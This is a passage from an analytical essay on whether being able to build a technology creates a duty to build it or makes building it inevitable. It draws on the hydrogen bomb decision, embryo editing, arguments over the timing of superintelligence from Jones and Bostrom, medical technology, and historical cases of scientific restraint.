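The Commission split three to two against going ahead for the time being. Its chairman set out both sides in a memorandum to President Harry Truman (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). The commissioners agreed that the Super had no apparent peaceful use, that the Russians could probably develop one about as quickly as the Americans, and that the United States could detect the first Soviet test. Gordon Dean, in the minority, objected that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Henry Smyth, in the majority, thought the government could more easily reverse a decision to wait than one to go ahead at full speed.

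McGeorge Bundy, who later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, described what followed in The New York Review of Books. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to, and that American restraint wouldn't stop anyone else from building it. By 19 January he was persuaded. On 31 January he met his three advisers on the question, Lilienthal among them, for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, and all three nodded. "In that case," Truman said, "we have no choice." (The story comes from an assistant to Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards. Oxford University Press gives a different remark, "What the hell are we waiting for?", but also has Truman deciding before the meeting.)

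In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), Truman announced that the Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the "so-called hydrogen or superbomb". His letter to Lilienthal the same day directed the Commission to find out whether such a weapon was technically feasible (Truman, 1950, *Papers of Harry S Truman*). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

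The "can" in Truman's question was about the Russians. He argued that Americans had to try to build the bomb because somebody else might succeed. He didn't argue that they ought to build it because they could, and he could hardly have done so while asking the Commission to find out whether they could.

Whether Truman really had "no choice" is debatable. Bundy thought he chose correctly between the options his advisers gave him, but that they had left out the best one, an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test a thermonuclear weapon. Neither side could be sure it had such a weapon without testing it, and each could detect the other's tests from outside its borders, so the agreement would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. Both countries could have continued theoretical work. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something close to this, but no one asked them to develop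 the idea, and no one suggested a test ban to Truman.

Stalin might well have refused. The Soviet Union had already rejected an American plan to control atomic energy, and Bundy found no sign that Soviet leaders hesitated over the hydrogen bomb. But the offer would have been fairly safe to make. The physicist Herbert York compared the two countries' later tests and concluded that the Americans would have had time to catch up even if they had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged the committee's opposition basically correct. Bundy found the technical argument convincing but thought that any president who held back would have suffered severe political damage if the Russians had then seemed to get ahead. If so, part of the pressure on Truman came from American voters.

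### Technically sweet

After Truman's order, the work went badly. Oppenheimer recalled that by 1951 there were still things to do, but "no program of which you could see the end". That spring, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a new approach. Wellerstein (2015) explains in *Oppenheimer, Unredacted* that in the old design, an atomic bomb was supposed to start a little fusion at one end of a long tube of fuel, and the reaction would then spread along it. In the new one, radiation from the atomic bomb first squeezed a capsule of fuel to a very high density, which made it much easier to ignite. The United States tested a device of this kind on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union set off a weapon that used some fusion in 1953, and one based on the same principle as the American design in 1955.

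In 1954 the Commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer could still be trusted with secrets, partly because he had opposed the Super. On 13 April he gave an explanation that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton later applied to his own work: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". People argue about what to do with it, he said, "only after you have had your technical success". He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb, which he thought nobody had opposed making. He also found it hard to imagine that "the tone of our report would have been the same" if the committee had known in late 1949, when it wrote the report, what it knew by early 1951. He added that some other members would probably disagree.

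Three days later he called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing". He said people could reasonably argue that it made little technical sense, and therefore also that they didn't want the weapon even if they could have it. But the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Once he saw how to build the weapon, it was clear to him that "one had to at least make the thing", and the only remaining questions were the military, political and humane ones about what to do with it.

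He may have been confessing that a beautiful design had overcome his scruples, but his career depended on the hearing, so he had every reason to blame his earlier opposition on a bad design that had since been replaced. He also told the board that, with the later knowledge, the committee would have thought it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon from the enemy and should have recommended going "ahead full steam". If American physicists could find a workable design, Soviet physicists probably could too. The invention may therefore have changed his mind by making the bomb attractive, by making a Soviet bomb more likely, or both, and his testimony doesn't show which.

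In either case, Oppenheimer's habit of building first and arguing later works only if people can make a weapon without using it. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing, asked whether he made a sharp distinction between the two. Oppenheimer answered that there was one, "but in fact we have not made it". He had already told Gray that his moral convictions about the hydrogen bomb developed when he realised that "we would tend to use any weapon we had". If he was right, people who wait until a weapon works to argue against using it are likely to lose the argument.

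### How technical the objections were

Perhaps the advisers had objected to the Super only because they thought it a poor use of resources, and not on principle. Wellerstein thinks the public has wrongly remembered Oppenheimer as a dove. Oppenheimer opposed the hydrogen bomb partly because he wanted hundreds of smaller atomic bombs instead, and both needed the same reactors. The old hydrogen bomb design required tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. For every atom of tritium that a reactor made, it made one fewer atom of plutonium, which weighs about 80 times as much. Dean, who chaired the Commission after Lilienthal, testified that the Super might mean giving up 20 to 80 plutonium bombs and still not work. At about 6 kilograms of plutonium each, 20 bombs contained 120 kilograms. Reactors could have made only 1.5 kilograms of tritium in place of that plutonium, or 6 kilograms in place of the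 plutonium for 80 bombs.

Several members confirmed that this mattered to them. Fermi feared that the Super would set back the ordinary atomic programme, and Conant said he had opposed it on "a combination of political and strategic and highly technical considerations". The committee had also written that its reasons came "in large part from the technical nature of the super".

The Super's power had no upper limit, a technical fact that was also the main ground for the moral objection. The committee thought that the bomb would probably work. Oppenheimer told the hearing that "lack of feasibility is not the ground" for its recommendations, although saying that it was would have helped him. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, when the Commission's lawyer asked whether the annex he signed had opposed only a crash effort, he answered, "No. It opposed the program."

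So the moral objection was real, but technical doubt seems to have made it easier to hold. An adviser who thinks that a weapon is wicked and that it may waste plutonium gives up little by opposing it. We can't tell how many of the eight would have opposed a hydrogen bomb that was cheap and certain to work. Fermi and Rabi might have, since their judgement that the weapon was evil "in any light" didn't depend on its cost.

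### What changed between the decisions

The order of events makes it possible to partly separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of feasibility.

| Period | Workable design | Soviet atomic bomb | What the Americans did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 to August 1949 | No | No | Studied the Super without urgency |
| September 1949 to early 1951 | No | Yes | Advisers objected; Truman ordered an all-out effort |
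| Spring 1951 onwards | Yes | Yes | Oppenheimer dropped his opposition; Los Alamos built and tested the bomb |

The hydrogen bomb design was no better in the autumn of 1949 than it had been that spring, as Oppenheimer's letter to Conant shows, but the Soviet Union now had an atomic bomb. This is strong evidence that rivalry drove Truman's decision. Feasibility also mattered, because Truman would be unlikely to have ordered a weapon that his advisers thought impossible, and Oppenheimer believed that without the ideas of 1951 the country would not have had a hydrogen bomb in 1954. But there had been a reasonable prospect of success for years, and no one in government had acted on it.

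The effect of the new design on the scientists is harder to judge, because since 1949 the president had overruled them and war had broken out in Korea. By Oppenheimer's account, the committee never again raised the moral and political questions in its later reports on the Super, and those reports began well before Teller and Ulam had their idea. Some of the resistance had therefore ended before there was a technically appealing design to build.

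Even so, the scientists' attitude mattered more than that of most advisers. In November 1949 the commissioners had warned Truman that an all-out programme would need the scientific community's support, and that he was doubtful to get it unless leading scientists agreed with the policy. A president's order to look for an invention can't ensure that anyone will think of it. If the new design won over physicists who would otherwise have stayed away, it removed one of the few remaining obstacles to a weapon that the government had already decided to build for other reasons.

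## Whether there is a duty to build

Some physicists stayed at Los Alamos because they thought more Americans would die in the war with Japan if they stopped work. Their reasoning is also the best argument for a duty to build a new technology. If the technology would save lives, then more people will die if it is delayed, and whoever causes the delay is partly to blame for those deaths.

Like Singer's principle, this argument bases the duty on the lives that could be saved, not on the ability to build the technology. But if it works, it leads to the same practical conclusion as the duty claim for any technology that would save enough people. That depends on whether the benefit is real, whether delay would cause its loss, and whether the risks are smaller than the benefit or at least reversible.

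### The case for editing embryos

In 2015 Chinese scientists published the first study in which anyone had used gene editing on human embryos. Commentaries in *Nature* and *Science* urged researchers to stop or avoid such work. Savulescu, Pugh and colleagues (2015), in *The moral imperative to continue gene editing research on human embryos*, replied that researchers ought to carry on. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

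1. About 6% of babies have a serious birth defect that is genetic or partly genetic, which is nearly 8 million children a year. Chronic diseases in people under 70 account for 35% of all deaths.
2. Precise gene editing could virtually eradicate genetic birth defects and prevent a good deal of chronic disease.
3. Existing methods can't do this. Couples who use IVF can already test their embryos and pick a healthy one, but for diseases that involve many genes they might need hundreds of thousands of embryos to choose from.
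4. Anyone who intentionally refrains from life-saving research is morally responsible for the foreseeable, avoidable deaths of the people it would have saved.
5. Scientists can do the research without harming anyone.
6. So they have a moral duty to continue it.

Step 5 is convincing for the study that started the argument. The Chinese team used embryos formed from one egg and two sperm, which never develop into a baby. The study had found many unintended mutations, and Savulescu and his colleagues thought it would be "highly unethical" to bring an edited embryo to term before scientists were very confident that the method was safe. Three of them repeated the distinction later that year in a blog post, *Engineering a Consensus*, whose subtitle recommends editing embryos for research and not for reproduction. They were defending a duty to find out how to do something, which doesn't imply a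 duty to do it.

Step 2 is much too optimistic. Doctors can edit an embryo only in a dish, and most people conceive without IVF. Many birth defects come from unpredictable new mutations or are only partly genetic. Even a perfect technique would therefore reach few of those 8 million children, unless couples in general switched to IVF.

Step 4 is too strong as well. A biologist who studies malaria is intentionally refraining from research on cancer, and by this standard would be responsible for deaths from every disease except malaria. But Savulescu and his colleagues were answering people who wanted to stop others from doing the research. Someone who holds back a lifeguard is far more to blame for a drowning than a sunbather who never learned to swim. So the argument supports a duty not to obstruct life-saving research without a good reason, and only a much weaker duty to do it ourselves.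 A later paper by Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu, *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing*, uses similar arguments to conclude only that pursuing the technology is morally permissible.

### Andreessen's charge of murder

Marc Andreessen, the American investor who co-founded Netscape, applied the argument to AI in a 2023 manifesto. In a passage reprinted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*, he lists causes of death that he says AI could fix, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that undeveloped AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) responded by asking about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end.

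The word "any" makes the claim easy to refute. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a drug reviewer for the American government, kept asking the company that wanted to sell thalidomide for better evidence that the drug was safe. Her delay kept it off the American market until doctors elsewhere discovered that it had deformed thousands of babies. But delay can also kill. In 1988 people with AIDS protested outside Kelsey's agency because they were dying while it considered new drugs. Whether slowing a technology leads to deaths depends on how dangerous the technology is, and people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

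Andreessen also uses "AI" for very different systems. A car doesn't need superintelligence to avoid a crash. A government could slow the training of the largest general-purpose models and leave self-driving cars and drug-design programs alone. A defender of faster AI responds to this point in the discussion under *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on a forum about how to do the most good. The defender argues that medical progress needs factories, supply chains and whole industries as well as discoveries. More spending on medical research in 1925, for example, wouldn't have produced MRI scanners, because nobody could yet make liquid helium on a large scale. The defender concludes that general-purpose AI would save far more people than specialised tools because it can do many kinds of work, and that it is dangerous for the same reason. If that is right, we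 can't have the benefits without the risks, and we have to weigh them against each other.

Someone who votes to slow AI down because they fear a catastrophe is not a murderer, since a murderer intends someone to die and this person is trying to keep people alive. They may be mistaken, and many people could die as a result. But if honest mistakes of this kind were murder, Andreessen would also be guilty if AI turned out to be as dangerous as its critics fear.

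### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the 8.2 billion people alive. If an AI would either end all these deaths at launch or kill everyone, 62 million people would die during a year's delay, but each percentage point the delay took off the risk would save 82 million lives on average. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

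The essay against the longtermist argument gives two trade-offs consistent with this calculation. Its author would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not ten years' delay to cut it by one point, since nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. The author still favours acceleration, believing that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. Planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them, but nobody would be left to fix an AI that caused human extinction.

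Even 62 million is too high an estimate of the deaths that a year's delay in building powerful AI would cause. Some people would die in accidents whatever AI discovered, and new medicines need trials, factories and clinics before they reach anyone.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The American economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking to become richer. In the simplest model in *The AI Dilemma*, published in 2024, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep the wealth it has gained, and Jones uses the model to work out when it should stop.

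In Jones's model, each additional year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of losing everything. Continuing is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption. Jones starts with a value of six times, so continuing is worthwhile at first. How long it stays worthwhile depends almost entirely on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer.

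Suppose utility is logarithmic, meaning that each 10% rise in consumption adds the same benefit however rich people are. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, which is when people are about 55 times as rich as today. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

Now suppose that the benefit of extra money falls faster as people get richer, so that wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and can never rise above 7. The value of a year of life is now 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 1.57 times as rich, so society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Nobody with these preferences should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction for any amount of money, because a six-in-seven chance of a wellbeing of 7 is worth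 6, which they already have.

A fairly small change in how we value wealth lowers the acceptable risk from 33% to 4%. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) summarizes Jones's results and notes that the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers ordinary death rates. This is because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does. If AI merely doubled the time people had left, and living twice as long were twice as good, they should accept up to a 50% chance of dying immediately.

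### Bostrom on when to launch

This paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom surprised many readers because his earlier work did much to make people worry about extinction from AI. The paper argues that building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, in this case ordinary ageing and disease. Its calculations take a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

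Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. With a choice only between launching now and never launching, a launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

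Of course, waiting may make the launch safer. In the timing model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch (one in 40), and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year. Suppose that launching today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that research removes a tenth of the risk each year. The average life expectancy is then as follows:

- If we launch now, it is 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years.
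- If we wait a year, 97.5% of us survive the wait and the risk falls to 18%. That gives 0.975 × 0.82 × 1,400, or about 1,119 years, plus the year we spent waiting, which makes 1,120.
- If we wait five years, 88% of us survive and the risk falls to about 12%. Life expectancy is about 1,093 years.

The exact optimum comes from the formula

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Here *p* is 0.2, *r* is 0.105, *m*₀ is 0.025 and *m*₁ is 0.0007, so *t* is about 0.67 years, or eight months. The table gives the answers for some other cases.

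| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting for safety research is pointless if the research achieves nothing, and the wait can be short if it works very fast. The longest delays are justified when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

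In a more elaborate version, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. Risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best plan is usually to finish the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on the rates, which are guesses, and assumes that whoever finishes the system will be willing and able to pause.

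The paper describes the general pattern as robust, but some of the answers are very sensitive to its assumptions. The following four cases share the same facts about AI, including a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year. In the basic model, it is best to launch now. If people care 3% less about each further year, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch now again, and if people are moderately averse to gambling with their lives, it is best to wait 4.4 years.

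The result also depends heavily on the assumed death rate. A rate of 2.5% a year means about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the real rate of 0.75%, waiting a year in the worked example gives 0.9925 × 0.82 × 1,400 + 1, or about 1,140 years, 20 more than launching now. The best delay would then be several years instead of eight months, though not indefinite, because the death rate among people alive now will rise as they age.

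### What changes when future people count

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that it leaves out much of what people want, including that their children be happy and the world not end, even after their own deaths. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a very slim chance of immortality, in which case the human race would probably have died out long ago.

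Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He added that voters and governments care little about people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka replied that those who care less about such people may still care whether there are any.

Caring even a little about future generations changes the results a lot. One reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. In the case with a 20% risk and 10% progress, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6%, and people could still expect to live 1,008 years. If they were willing to give up half their life expectancy, the best delay was at least 28 years in every case.

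If only humanity's survival counts, and not the deaths of individuals, the only harm in delay is the chance that something else wipes us out while we wait. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) works out the timing on this basis. By Bostrom's account, we should launch when another year of safety research would add no more to our chance of survival than other dangers would take away. If those dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, then in the same example as before, we should wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%. Even so, Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

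The essay for acceleration rejects such reasoning because nobody can predict what our choices will do over millions of years. An AI that killed us might also build a civilisation of its own, so the future needn't be empty. The point about prediction is a good objection to most claims about the far future, but it is weaker here, because if everyone dies, we can be quite sure there will be no later human generations. Whether a civilisation of machines would make up for that is a question about values, and most people would probably say no.

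In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient can refuse risky surgery, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström thinks that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. The lack of consent is a serious problem for the surgical analogy, because people's interests in a launch differ, and a surgeon may not operate on a healthy person because another patient would benefit. As Bostrom acknowledges, someone old or gravely ill has much more reason to want an early launch than someone young and healthy.

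Even on its own terms, the argument that delay does harm doesn't establish a duty to launch superintelligence quickly. It does show that waiting has a real downside, and that anyone who wants a long pause should be able to say what the time is for. Bostrom says explicitly that his analysis implies no particular policy, and he lists ways a badly designed pause could make things worse, such as moving the work to less careful developers or becoming a permanent ban. An anti-ageing treatment that didn't need superintelligence would make waiting much less harmful, and funding the search for one carries hardly any risk of extinction.

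### From available to owed in medicine

A new life-saving treatment can create a duty to use it almost at once. In 1922, doctors in Toronto first gave insulin to diabetic children who would otherwise have died. The benefit was obvious within days, and nothing else worked. A doctor who had insulin and withheld it from such a child would have done something terrible. But people can come to feel the same obligation when the benefit is much less certain.

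Barbara Koenig, an American medical anthropologist, studied how this happens in *The Technological Imperative in Medical Practice* (1988). She did fieldwork among hospital staff using plasma exchange, in which a machine separates a patient's blood, discards the liquid part and returns the cells with a replacement fluid. Doctors hoped this would remove the antibodies that cause some diseases. At first the staff saw the treatment as experimental. With repetition it became routine, and they came to think of it as standard care before there was good evidence for many of its uses. They then felt morally obliged to offer it.

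This reverses the expected order, in which doctors establish that a treatment works, then conclude that they owe it to patients, and only then make it routine. Koenig studied a single treatment, so the fieldwork can't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere. It also doesn't show that the staff were wrong. But their feeling of obligation was no guide to which patients would benefit. Later trials found that plasma exchange helps people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which causes sudden paralysis, but not people with severe kidney disease from lupus.

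A treatment for breast cancer shows the harm this can do. In the 1990s many American doctors gave women with advanced breast cancer extremely high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow or blood cells. Some insurers refused to pay for it because it was unproven. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of a woman whose insurer had refused. The belief that patients were owed the treatment delayed the discovery that it didn't work. Women who could get it outside a trial had little reason to join one that might give them ordinary chemotherapy instead, so the trials took years to find enough patients. Most of the results arrived in 1999 and showed that the women who had the treatment lived no longer than the others and were made much sicker by it.

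The anthropologist Sharon Kaufman found a similar process on a larger scale in *Ordinary Medicine*, a 2015 book based on years of research among older American patients, their families and their doctors. In the chain Kaufman describes, companies and researchers develop a treatment, trials support it, Medicare (the government insurance for older people) agrees to pay for it, and it becomes the standard of care. Doctors then find it hard not to offer, and patients find it hard to refuse, even when they are very old and unsure that they want it. Unlike the breast cancer treatment, many of these treatments do prolong life. Kaufman worries that nobody in the chain has to ask whether a particular patient would be better off.

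Patients also find treatments hard to refuse because they expect to regret refusing. Tjeerd Tymstra, a Dutch medical sociologist, called this "anticipated decision regret" in a 1989 paper on the imperative character of medical technology. Tymstra drew on research with people whom doctors had offered new tests and treatments, such as couples considering IVF. Many went ahead even when the odds were poor, because they didn't want to wonder later whether they had done everything they could. Couples who decline IVF, unlike those who try it and fail, never learn whether it would have worked for them, so they can always imagine the child they might have had.

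This interpretation relied on people's explanations of their choices, which can be rationalisations, but later evidence supports it. In 2016 Noel Brewer and colleagues pooled 81 studies of regret and health behaviour, such as getting vaccinated. People who expected to regret doing nothing were more likely to act, and this link was stronger than the one between expecting to regret an action and avoiding it. Most such studies can't establish that the expected regret caused the behaviour.

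Trying a cheap and nearly harmless treatment to avoid later regret may be sensible. But anticipated regret gives more weight to one kind of mistake than the other, and for superintelligence the imbalance would be extreme. If a government delayed it for ten years and it then turned out to be safe, hundreds of millions of families could name someone whom an earlier launch might have saved, whereas nobody would be left to regret a hurried launch that killed everyone.

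## Whether everything that can be built gets built

Bostrom's calculations of when to launch superintelligence assume that someone can wait. If people will sooner or later build whatever they can, waiting can only postpone the launch. But this inevitability claim has several forms, and some are much easier to defend than others.

### Von Neumann, Gabor and Bostrom

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can We Survive Technology?*, argued that the Earth had become too small for its technology. New techniques affected the whole planet, while each government controlled only a piece of it. Discussing climate control and weapons even worse than the existing ones, he wrote that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited". He didn't think this made exploiting them right, since what we could do "is no index to what should be done". So he rejected the duty claim and accepted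 something close to the inevitability claim. He is often quoted as saying that technological possibilities are irresistible to man, but that sentence isn't in the essay.

He gave three reasons why banning dangerous technologies wouldn't work. First, harmful techniques are so close to useful ones that nobody can keep them apart for long. He thought even military secrecy separated weapons research from open science for only about five years. Second, a ban would have to cover the whole world, because anyone who broke it would gain an advantage over those who kept it. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their quarrels. Third, and most important in his view, prohibiting invention goes against the spirit of the industrial age. He thought people would accept a ban only after the disasters they feared had happened.

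Climate control was his main example. He expected governments to intervene in the climate within a few decades, perhaps by spreading thin layers of coloured material over ice to melt it. Governments had a military motive to try. According to *Climate Modification Schemes*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, American military agencies paid for research on "climatological warfare", which might have ruined Soviet harvests by causing a drought. Some scientists feared a race to control the weather alongside the nuclear arms race.

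That race to control the climate never really happened. American forces seeded clouds over Vietnam to wash out enemy supply routes, and many countries still seed clouds for rain, but no government has set out to change the climate of the whole planet. This is only partial evidence against the idea that whatever can be built gets built, because the possibility von Neumann had in mind never quite became "actual". He thought scientists would soon be able to predict the effects of an intervention in detail, and they still can't. However, a government could crudely cool the Earth by putting reflective particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanoes do, and none has tried.

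A simpler version, Gabor's law, is named after Dennis Gabor, the Hungarian-British physicist who invented holography. People usually state it as "what can be made will be made", though some replace "will" with "must", which turns a forecast into an order. Taken literally, the forecast is false. Building one thing uses money, materials and labor that could have gone to another, so people can't build everything that is possible. They also abandon things they have built. Airlines stopped flying Concorde in 2003, and none offered supersonic flights for the next two decades.

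Bostrom gives a more careful version in his 2009 paper *The Future of Humanity*. His *technological completion conjecture* holds that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless efforts at scientific and technological development effectively cease. The conjecture sets no deadline, and it is about capabilities rather than particular machines, so the end of Concorde doesn't refute it.

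Bostrom pointed out that the conjecture could be false even if research continued forever. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone to reach. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, while they continued to develop others. The second possibility matters most to anyone who wants to restrain a dangerous technology without ending all research, and we can judge how likely it is only from what people have actually done.

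### Simultaneous invention

The best evidence for the inevitability claim is that different people so often invent the same thing independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the same patent office on the same day, 14 February 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three.

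The usual explanation is that once the necessary parts and knowledge exist, many capable people can see what to do with them. If Bell had died as a child, we would probably still have had telephones at about the same time. So one inventor's refusal is unlikely to stop a technology for long. The same seems true of AI, since frontier developers have often matched each other's models within months.

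But these lists contain only things that people did invent, so we can't use them to estimate how many possible inventions nobody has made. Ogburn and Thomas also defined "the same invention" loosely, counting several quite different boats as the steamboat. More importantly, hardly anyone was trying to stop Bell, Gray or the builders of steamboats. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a technology will arrive if one person holds back while everyone else is free to continue, but much weaker evidence about what happens when most of the people who could build it agree not to, or when governments forbid it.

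Saying that something will "eventually" be built also leaves open how long it will take. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody builds a certain weapon, so the chance that it exists after ten years is 65%. If a treaty reduces the yearly chance to 1%, the chance after ten years is less than 10%, and it takes 69 years to reach 50%. Somebody will almost certainly build the weapon eventually in both cases, so "it is inevitable" is equally true with or without the treaty, but the delay matters a great deal to people alive today.

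The weapon isn't certain to be built even "in the end", because a small yearly chance adds up to near certainty only if it doesn't shrink too quickly. If the chance starts at 1% and then falls by a twentieth every year, perhaps because a taboo grows stronger or the people with the right skills retire, the chance that anyone ever builds the weapon is only about 18%.

The conjecture also does not settle which machine will provide a capability, who will control that machine or what else it will be able to do. If people are bound to find cures for most diseases, they might find them with AI systems that can do nothing else, or with a superintelligence that can do almost anything. Bostrom himself concluded that even if every capability is coming, people can influence the order, so they should try to delay the dangerous ones and hurry the ones that protect us.

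### A pause that scientists meant to end

In this report, restraint means deciding not to develop or use a technology that is feasible and attractive to someone. The best-documented cases come from biology. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and other biologists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a method that many ordinary laboratories could use to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species.

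In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the group, such as giving bacteria new toxins or genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The following February about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions that matched the risk, including the use of weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The American government issued rules based on this agreement in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as no harm appeared.

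These biologists badly wanted to do the experiments, and some were competing with each other, so they gave something up by pausing. But the strict pause lasted less than a year, and they had always intended to continue. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria. Asilomar therefore isn't evidence against the claim that recombinant DNA was coming. The scientists controlled only when it came and how carefully they did the work.

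### Two restraints on making children

Human reproductive cloning is a better test, because scientists have held back from it for nearly thirty years. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Laboratories have since cloned mice, cattle, dogs and, in 2017, monkeys. In 2013 scientists in Oregon made cloned human embryos and took stem cells from them. Nobody has shown that the remaining steps would work in people, but there is no obvious reason to think they couldn't.

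A few people did want to try. In 2001 the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori announced plans to clone a human, and in 2002 a company connected with a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity said it had succeeded, but it never produced any evidence. Dozens of countries have made human cloning a crime, but the United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration and the United States has no national ban, so there was never the worldwide enforcement that von Neumann thought a prohibition needed.

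Human cloning is a clear case of restraint, but a fairly easy one, because the law wasn't the only thing discouraging it. Cloning is dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and the Chinese team that cloned monkeys put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. Cloning also offers very little that people can't get in some other way, since most couples who want children want their own rather than a copy of one parent. The case is therefore only limited evidence that a government could restrain something profitable.

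The case does count against von Neumann's view that nobody can separate the useful from the harmful for long. Making a cloned embryo for stem cells starts with the same steps as making a cloned baby. Countries that allow the first and forbid the second ban putting the embryo into a womb, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody has broken that ban.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but clinics already had a safe way to keep him from passing it on, so the editing exposed the girls to a large risk for very little benefit. A third edited child was born the next year. Scientists around the world condemned the work, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

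People who believe in inevitability can point out that it took only one person, He Jiankui, to produce the first gene-edited babies in 2018. The method was cheap, the parents were willing, and the guidelines of the time didn't stop him. But thousands of people had the skills to repeat his work, and by late 2025 nobody else had announced such a birth. A 2020 survey found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing (changes that children would pass on to their own children) and none that expressly allowed it. Restraint didn't prevent the first case, but it seems to have kept others from repeating it for at least seven years.

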